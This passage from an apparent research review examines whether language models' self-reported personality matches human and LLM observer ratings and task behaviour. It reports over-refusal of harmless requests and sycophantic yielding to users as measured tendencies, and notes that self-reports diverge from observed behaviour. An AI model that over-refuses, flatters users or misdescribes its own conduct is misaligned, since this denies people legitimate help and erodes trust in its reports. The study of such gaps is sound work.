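| Assigned symptoms | Self-report on one description | Observers on one description | Self-report, turn 6 to turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 to turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 | 28.2 to 28.4 | 17.5 to 14.0 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.8 to 16.8 | 13.2 to 10.8 |
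| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| No role | 14.7 | 2.2 | 14.9 to 15.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

The self-reports stayed almost constant during the conversation, while the observers saw fewer and fewer symptoms in the models with high or moderate levels. A researcher who relied on self-report alone would have concluded that the models kept up their roles perfectly.

The models without a role were not instructed what to report. They described themselves as having moderate symptoms, yet the observers found almost none. Part of the gap may come from a habit of choosing answers near the middle of the scale. A score of 14.7 over twelve statements averages 1.2 per statement, close to the midpoint of what is evidently a scale from 0 to 3.

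Five psychologists rated 20 of the workday descriptions to check the observer models. Their average ratings agreed with the models' at .95, on a measure that also counts differences in level as disagreement. This is good evidence that language models can score obvious symptoms in text, but the test was easy. Six of the descriptions came from high-symptom roles and six from low-symptom ones, so raters mostly had to tell very different texts apart. With so few texts, the true agreement could also be as low as .57. The psychologists did not rate the long conversations in which the decline appeared, where agreement among the three models fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18.

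The team's follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the decline was due more to the conversation than to the models forgetting their roles. When simulated students chatted freely with a friend, observers' ratings of the high-symptom roles fell by 4.0 points. When the researchers kept asking about lectures, group work and homework, the ratings fell by only 0.1. This fits relevance, the first step of Funder's realistic accuracy model, because the target has fewer occasions to seem distracted when the conversation drifts to other topics.

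The follow-up also defends self-report against the objection that the model just reads its instructions. The roles were short descriptions such as "frequently struggles to maintain attention", while the questionnaire included statements that shared no words with them, such as one about avoiding new challenges because of low self-confidence. To answer consistently, a model has to work out what else is likely to be true of such a person. This takes real ability, so the self-reports are more than copying. But the model still infers its answers from the description, as a novelist could for a character before writing any dialogue.

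Self-report and peer-report can also err in the same direction. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) based its roles on five published cases, so the real patients' scores were known. One patient scored 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the six models playing that patient gave themselves average scores of 4.08 to 5.37. Observers who read only what the models had written also rated the cases too high. The models gave nearly the highest possible answers about body dissatisfaction however severe the case was, presumably because they relied on a stereotype of the illness.

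Agreement among the observers in that study was only .14 to .43, even though they came from the same three companies as the raters in the ADHD study, where agreement was .90. The range of cases probably explains much of the difference. Raters easily agree on how to rank texts that range from no symptoms to severe ones, but not texts that all sound severe. High agreement on a mixed set therefore doesn't guarantee that observers can distinguish similar targets, such as ordinary chatbots, most of which are polite and calm.

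### Measuring only the impression

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) make the more modest claim that they measure perceived personality, the impression a model's words create, rather than a trait the model has. GPT-5.2 produced 1,080 conversations in English and as many in Japanese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them. Nagao and colleagues hoped that using another company's model as the judge would avoid models' tendency to favour text like their own.

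The study varied the personality in the prompt, the role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and the style (emotional, rational or unspecified). Even with no personality in the prompt, GPT-5.2 seemed more conscientious in a shop and more open in a casual chat. A rational style made it seem more conscientious but less extraverted, and an emotional style made it seem more agreeable but less emotionally stable. In casual chats, style accounted for about 64% of the variation in perceived conscientiousness, and an explicit instruction to be conscientious for about 7%. Perceived neuroticism, by contrast, depended mostly on the instruction about that trait.

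Agreement between Gemini and a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranged from .50 for agreeableness to .90 for neuroticism. No people rated the conversations, so even the claim about impressions covers only how two models rate a third. Nagao and colleagues cite Wright and colleagues to support using a model as judge, but those results concern what people said about their own lives. Still, the narrow claim about impressions fits the evidence. It also matters in practice for peer-report, because an observer who meets a model only as a salesperson may be describing how salespeople behave rather than the model itself.

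### What would qualify as a peer

Psychologists accept parents and supervisors as informants because these people know the target, even though they aren't the target's equals. A language model's peer could therefore be another model or a human user, as long as the peer has enough information about the target and rates it independently.

Huang and Hadfi's simulated observers have little acquaintance with their targets. A simulated cousin shares no past with the target and has only one line in a prompt about the relationship and five short conversations to go on, so it is more like a stranger who has watched a few scenes. Family observers rated targets as more agreeable than workplace observers did. Since no observer had lived with a target, the difference must come from the situations GPT-4o generated or from its assumptions about how relatives see each other.

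A model would need repeated contact with the target model in several settings to judge it well, just as human roommates needed time to judge each other. If the judging model can't retrieve earlier conversations, researchers would have to give it a memory or a collection of transcripts. With transcripts, it could learn far more about the target than a friend knows about a person.

The target also has to stay the same. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), researchers replaced the model behind an agent after ten rounds of activity. The new model received its predecessor's history, so when it assessed itself, it was judging another model's record. Similarly, a user who has used a chatbot for a year may have dealt with several models under one name.

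Using a separate conversation is not enough to make a model an independent judge. In the same experiment, models rated their own and each other's records for signs of inner experience, on a scale from 1 to 10. Some models gave their own records a 1, while other models gave theirs an 8.3. Those that rated themselves low mostly rated the others low too, so the ratings depend heavily on which model gives them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem with judgments of ability. Models overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. A good panel of peers would therefore include models that make different mistakes, and probably people.

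Peers can judge a model's performance well on questions with an answer key. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents evaluated themselves and one another on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The peers' scores correlated with accuracy at .90, compared with .54 for the self-scores. Personality has no answer key, but researchers could count how often a model contradicts users, checks its work or apologizes in thousands of real conversations, much as Vazire and Mehl counted laughter and phone calls. Huang and Hadfi showed that simulated peers agree with human readers more than self-reports do on some traits, but without such a record they could not test whether either predicts a model's later behavior.

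## Whether models' self-reports match what human raters see

Huang and Hadfi found that a model's self-ratings can differ from the impression it makes, but only two people checked this, on 16 cases. Other researchers have recruited hundreds of people to chat with models or read their replies, or have measured what models do in set tasks.

### Five hundred chatbots and their users

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o and paired each with one user. They used five adjectives to tell each chatbot to be extremely high or extremely low in one Big Five trait, and did not specify the other four. Each chatbot had one of five jobs: interviewing a job applicant, helping with problems in public service work, supporting someone in distress, planning a trip or teaching a difficult topic.

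After a conversation about the task, the user rated the chatbot's personality on 15 statements and then rated the quality of the interaction. The session took 10 to 15 minutes. The chatbot rated itself on the same 15 statements and on two longer questionnaires. The table gives average scores across the five jobs, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Self-report, told to be high | Self-report, told to be low | Users' rating, told to be high | Users' rating, told to be low |
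|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Agreeableness | 4.9 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Neuroticism | 4.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Openness | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The two groups' self-reports differed by more than three points on every trait. Users saw a large difference only in agreeableness (2.4 points); the differences they saw in the other traits were 0.5 to 1.0 points. Self-reports correlated with users' ratings at .58 for agreeableness and .20 to .33 for the other traits.

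As in Huang and Hadfi's simulation, the chatbots had the personality description in their context when they filled in the questionnaire, so their self-reports mostly repeat it. The users' ratings show that the description often did not change the conversation much. Even the chatbots instructed to be extremely neurotic scored below the midpoint of the scale. The effect also depended on the chatbot's job. Users rated careless tutors about as conscientious as careful ones (4.17 against 4.20), but rated careless travel planners as less conscientious than careful ones (3.20 against 4.60). Each of these averages comes from only ten chatbots, so the differences between jobs are uncertain.

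Zou and colleagues consider the correlations weak. They are not unusual for human raters who have just met the target, since strangers' ratings correlate with people's self-ratings at .10 to .27. But the chatbots had extreme personalities, unlike the ordinary people in those studies, so agreement should have been much easier. The self-reports were also only weakly related to the quality of the interaction. That is less of a problem for self-report, because a chatbot can correctly describe itself as talkative even if users don't enjoy the conversation more.

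### Self-reports and behaviour in psychological tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour instead of impressions. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
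- Social bias: the model pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews each answer and states its confidence again. This gives two scores, one for how well confidence matches accuracy and one for consistency.
- Sycophancy, or going along with a user's opinion: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

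Research on people provided an expected direction for most links between traits and behavior on tasks. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Among all links, the direction matched in 43% to 50% of cases for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, the only model clearly above chance.

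Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable and tested whether the models' scores predicted which ones had received the instruction. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had been instructed by about 37 or more, depending on the wording. An increase of one standard deviation in sycophancy multiplied those odds by 1.4 at most. The instruction thus strongly affected how models described themselves but had little effect on whether they gave in to users.

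These results are good evidence against using a Big Five questionnaire to predict how a model will behave. They are weaker evidence that models have no stable traits, because the figures for individual models compare each model with itself. The researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions), the randomness of the output and the random seed, then looked for links between changes in self-ratings and changes in behaviour. If a model has a stable tendency, much of that variation is noise. Similarly, psychologists wouldn't expect a woman who rates herself slightly more sociable on Tuesday than on Monday to talk more on Wednesday.

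The same team later tested whether the questionnaire was at fault. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above .20, while intentions correlate with it at about .47. They therefore asked 11 models about specific behaviour in the coming task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully, and kept the answers in the same conversation as the task.

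Self-reports now predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions do. The correlations were .67 for honesty, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking, or .40 on average. The Big Five, tested in the same way, reached .06 to .07 at best. On the bias task the correlation was −.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The experiment doesn't show that models do so for the same reason.

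When the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations, the link disappeared for most models, and the drop was sharpest for sycophancy. In a shared conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that asking a model to evaluate a policy, such as playing cautiously, tended to make it adopt that policy. So part of the .40 probably comes from the questionnaire changing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Separate conversations are the relevant test for a company that wants to know how its chatbot will treat a customer who starts a new conversation.

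### A questionnaire about what models do

The Big Five may also suit models poorly because they describe how people differ. Models might accurately report how wordy or cautious they are, even if they answer questions about parties inconsistently. Juan Manuel Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests this possibility by replacing human traits with traits on which models differ.

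Contreras started from twelve tendencies that other researchers had seen vary between models, including agreeing with users to please them, refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested detail and apologizing. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements for models to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with a choice of four replies, for a total of 300 items. The statements describe behaviour instead of feelings, and they avoid words like "unnecessarily" because every model would deny doing something unnecessarily. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

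Factor analysis then grouped the statements whose ratings rose and fell together. Of the 240 rated statements, 100 fell clearly into five groups.

| Trait | Statements | One of the statements | Effect of agreeing on the score | What human raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" | Lowers it | Whether the reply fitted the user's situation or was generic |
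| Deference | 26 | "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question" | Lowers it | Whether the model deferred to the user or offered its own judgement |
| Guardedness | 16 | "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" | Raises it | Whether the model held back from engaging |
| Boldness | 10 | "I take creative risks in my responses" | Raises it | Whether the approach was original or conventional |
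| Verbosity | 19 | "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer" | Raises it | Whether the model gave more information than the user wanted |

The scales are very reliable, with Cronbach's alpha between .930 and .974. The models' scores from the first 15 runs correlate with those from the last 15 at .965 or more. Each model therefore describes itself in nearly the same way every time. But both halves of the data come from the same 25 models, so their agreement doesn't show that the five traits would appear in other models. The verbosity group changed a good deal when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models.

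A more serious problem is that the scales don't correct for a tendency to agree with statements. In the published scoring key, every statement within a scale counts in the same direction. A model that rated all hundred statements 5 would get the highest possible score on guardedness, boldness and verbosity and the lowest on responsiveness and deference. Agreeing that instructions are only a starting point lowers the responsiveness score, but so does agreeing with the opposite statement, "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated".

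Contreras acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may have inflated the reliability figures. It could also have shaped the traits, since Meyer and colleagues found that response bias accounts for most of the differences between models on a human questionnaire. The three strongest correlations between the scales, including −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, are all in the direction this habit would produce. But the habit can't be the whole explanation. If it were, all five scales would rank the models in the same order or exactly the reverse, and most pairs of scales are only weakly related.

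### What the raters saw

To find out how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, including questions about when the Roman Empire fell, whether to boil an expensive steak for twenty minutes, and whether magic mushrooms could help a depressed friend. Each model responded to each prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 responses.

Three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) rated the responses on all five traits. No judge rated models from its own company. The main standard was a set of ratings by 151 people, recruited through the research website Prolific, who rated a subset of 300 responses. Each person rated six responses, and a typical model received 37 ratings. People and judges used the same five statements, one for each trait.

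The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last column shows how reliable the models' average human ratings are.

| Trait | Self-report and humans (95% interval) | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
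| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 (−.07 to .18) | .13 | .51 | |

Humans and judges agreed at .51 on average, so the models' responses differ in ways that both kinds of rater can recognize. The models' self-reports barely agreed with the human ratings. The intervals for single traits are very wide, but the interval for the average is narrower, and its upper limit of .18 rules out moderate agreement across the five traits. For comparison, students' self-reports in Vazire and Mehl's recorder study correlated at .26 with their daily behaviour, although that study measured a very different set of behaviours.

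Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the result. Correcting for the ratings' reliability of .62 changes the correlation for guardedness from −.14 to −.18 (−.14 / √.62). After this correction and a tiny one for the self-reports, the correlations for four of the five traits are still between −.18 and .26.

Verbosity is the exception, because its correlation rises from .40 to about .71 after correction. The interval for the uncorrected figure includes zero, but a second analysis also supports a link. When Contreras compared the models separately on each prompt, self-reported verbosity correlated positively with human ratings on 13 of the 20 prompts, with an average correlation of .22. No other trait showed a reliable positive link of this kind.

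However, models that call themselves verbose don't necessarily write more. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words in a response, and at .35 with offers of further help, such as "would you like" and "let me know". This makes sense because many of the scale's statements concern caveats, preambles and offers instead of length. Its statements also describe one kind of behaviour more clearly than those of the other scales, which may be why it worked best.

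Contreras concludes that self-report and open-ended behaviour are largely unconnected in current models, and that the use of human trait words can't be the cause. The study supports the second conclusion only in part, because it removes the borrowed human traits but some of its new scales fit their names poorly. A model's responsiveness score depends on statements that human raters would hardly recognize as responsiveness, so its score could differ from theirs even if the model described itself accurately. A fairer test would have the models rate themselves on the same five statements that the human raters used.

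### Why guardedness doesn't fit the human pattern

In people, self-ratings and other people's ratings agree best on traits that are easy to observe and neither especially good nor bad to have. Verbosity fits this pattern well, since readers can easily see unrequested text. Guardedness should be at least as easy to observe, since human raters judged it more reliably than any other trait and agreed with the LLM judges most closely on it. However, ratings of guardedness correlated at −.14 with the models' self-reports.

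The mismatch can be large for individual models. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but the raters judged it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

Contreras suggests that evaluativeness is the reason. Developers train models to be careful, so a model may describe itself as careful regardless of how cautiously it behaves, but developers may value extra detail less in training. The idea fits the human findings, but it is still a guess because nobody has measured how good or bad these traits are by the standards of a model's training. It also doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less cautious than other models did.

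Observability may also help human raters more than it helps the model. A talkative man has heard himself talk for years, but a model that answers a questionnaire in a new conversation has no record of its earlier replies, which raters can read. Anything it knows about its own caution, for example, must come from training.

A simpler explanation is that the scale mostly measures something other than what the human raters judged. Only six of its 16 statements concern refusing or distrusting requests. Most of the others describe an impersonal or matter-of-fact style, such as keeping one's own perspective out of a response. The raters judged whether the model "held back from fully engaging with what was asked", and a model can be impersonal without holding anything back. An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected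 the scoring direction of some statements.

The prompts also matter. A question about litter boxes calls for little caution. On the four prompts chosen to bring out caution, such as a request for a realistic scene about getting a fake driving licence, the correlation between self-report and human ratings was .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. This could still be chance, because each model had only a handful of human ratings on those prompts, but it fits relevance, the first step of Funder's realistic accuracy model.

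### When self-reports agree with LLM judges

For responsiveness, by contrast, self-reports correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings, even though the human and LLM ratings correlated at .59 with each other. So a researcher who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have thought it worked.

Suppose that all three scores reflect one shared quality, such as how responsive a model really is, and otherwise differ only by unrelated errors. Let s, h and j be the correlations of the self-reports, the human ratings and the judges' ratings with that quality, none of them negative. Then:

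r(self, human) = s × h

r(self, judges) = s × j

r(human, judges) = h × j

Multiplying the last two correlations gives s × h × j². Since j² can't be greater than 1, this product can't be greater than s × h, so

r(self, human) ≥ r(self, judges) × r(human, judges) = .53 × .59 = .31

Contreras gets a minimum of .32 from the unrounded figures. The observed correlation of .18 is well below this, which suggests that self-reports and judges share something that human ratings lack. Noise in the human ratings would not produce this pattern by itself, because it lowers h and therefore both sides of the inequality.

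With 25 models, though, the shortfall could easily be chance. The interval for the correlation between self-reports and human ratings runs from −.21 to .46, which includes .32. Contreras estimated the shortfall directly at −.14, with an interval from −.36 to .07, so a single shared quality remains possible. The models are also not independent, because ten of them come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and models from one company share data and training methods.

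Another test checked only whether self-reports agree more closely with judges than with humans, and it just reached significance (p = .042). But such a difference could have appeared on any of five traits. If the tests were independent and no real difference existed, the chance of at least one result significant at the .05 level would be about 23% (1 − .95⁵).

If the pattern is real, response length doesn't explain it. Length can influence the judges, whose verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for humans. But when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reported responsiveness and the judges' ratings rose from .53 to .67. Contreras suspects the cause is a shared idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which the judges and the other models acquired from similar training. A model could then describe itself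 in those terms and write in a way that the judges rate highly, even if human readers didn't find it especially responsive.

The same problem could affect other studies in which models rate models. Nagao and colleagues, for example, checked their judge against a second model but not against people. Only a comparison with human ratings would reveal a preference that both judges share. Contreras's results also suggest that the risk varies by trait, since humans and judges agreed well on guardedness (.63) and poorly on deference (.25).

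### Other ways for a model to describe itself

Zou and colleagues, Han and colleagues and Contreras all had models rate statements on numerical scales, which models answer with the biases described earlier. None of them asked a model to describe its behaviour freely and compared that description with what human raters saw. A model might write that it is brief with simple questions and long-winded about health, which could be accurate even if its ratings on a verbosity scale were not.

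In Contreras's 60 scenarios, which covered the same twelve tendencies as the rated statements, the model chose the reply it would be most likely to give. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of how models describe themselves in general. The comparison with human raters used only the rated statements.

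The results also don't directly test the method Karra and colleagues used in 2022, which treats a model's text as an analogue of self-report and gives the model no rating scale to fill in. Someone could test that method by running it on current models and comparing its scores with human ratings of the models' ordinary replies. The low correlations are a reason to require this check, but they don't show how well the 2022 scores would have matched human ratings.

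### Human raters as peers

The human raters in these studies were much like strangers who give peer-reports. Zou's users had a single conversation with the chatbot they rated. Contreras's raters knew even less, because each judged a few separate replies and never a model as a whole. Neither group had the acquaintance that makes a friend's or relative's report valuable. But both had an independent human view of the target, which Huang and Hadfi's simulated observers lacked.

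People who can rate current models aren't difficult to find. Contreras required raters to live in an English-speaking country, use English as their main language and have a good record on Prolific, and paid them $2.50 each, or about $380 for all 151. Karra and colleagues had wanted to avoid the choices needed to qualify suitable peers. Contreras still had to make some of them, such as how many replies each person should see, but for a chatbot these are ordinary decisions about sample size. People could also have rated GPT-2's text, though it would have been harder.

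More reliable ratings would not cost much more. A typical model's 37 ratings gave a reliability of .62 for guardedness but only .31 for verbosity. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching .80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and about 330 for verbosity. At the same rate of pay, 330 ratings for each of 25 models would cost around $3,400. But more raters wouldn't make up for the small number of models. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

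Regular users of a chatbot, whom none of these studies recruited, may be more useful as raters than a larger group of paid raters. Many people now use the same chatbot every day for work, advice or company, and they see it in far more situations than a paid rater does. In people, agreement with self-ratings rises from strangers to friends to relatives, so regular users might agree with a model's self-report more than these raters did. They might instead agree with one another that the self-report is wrong.
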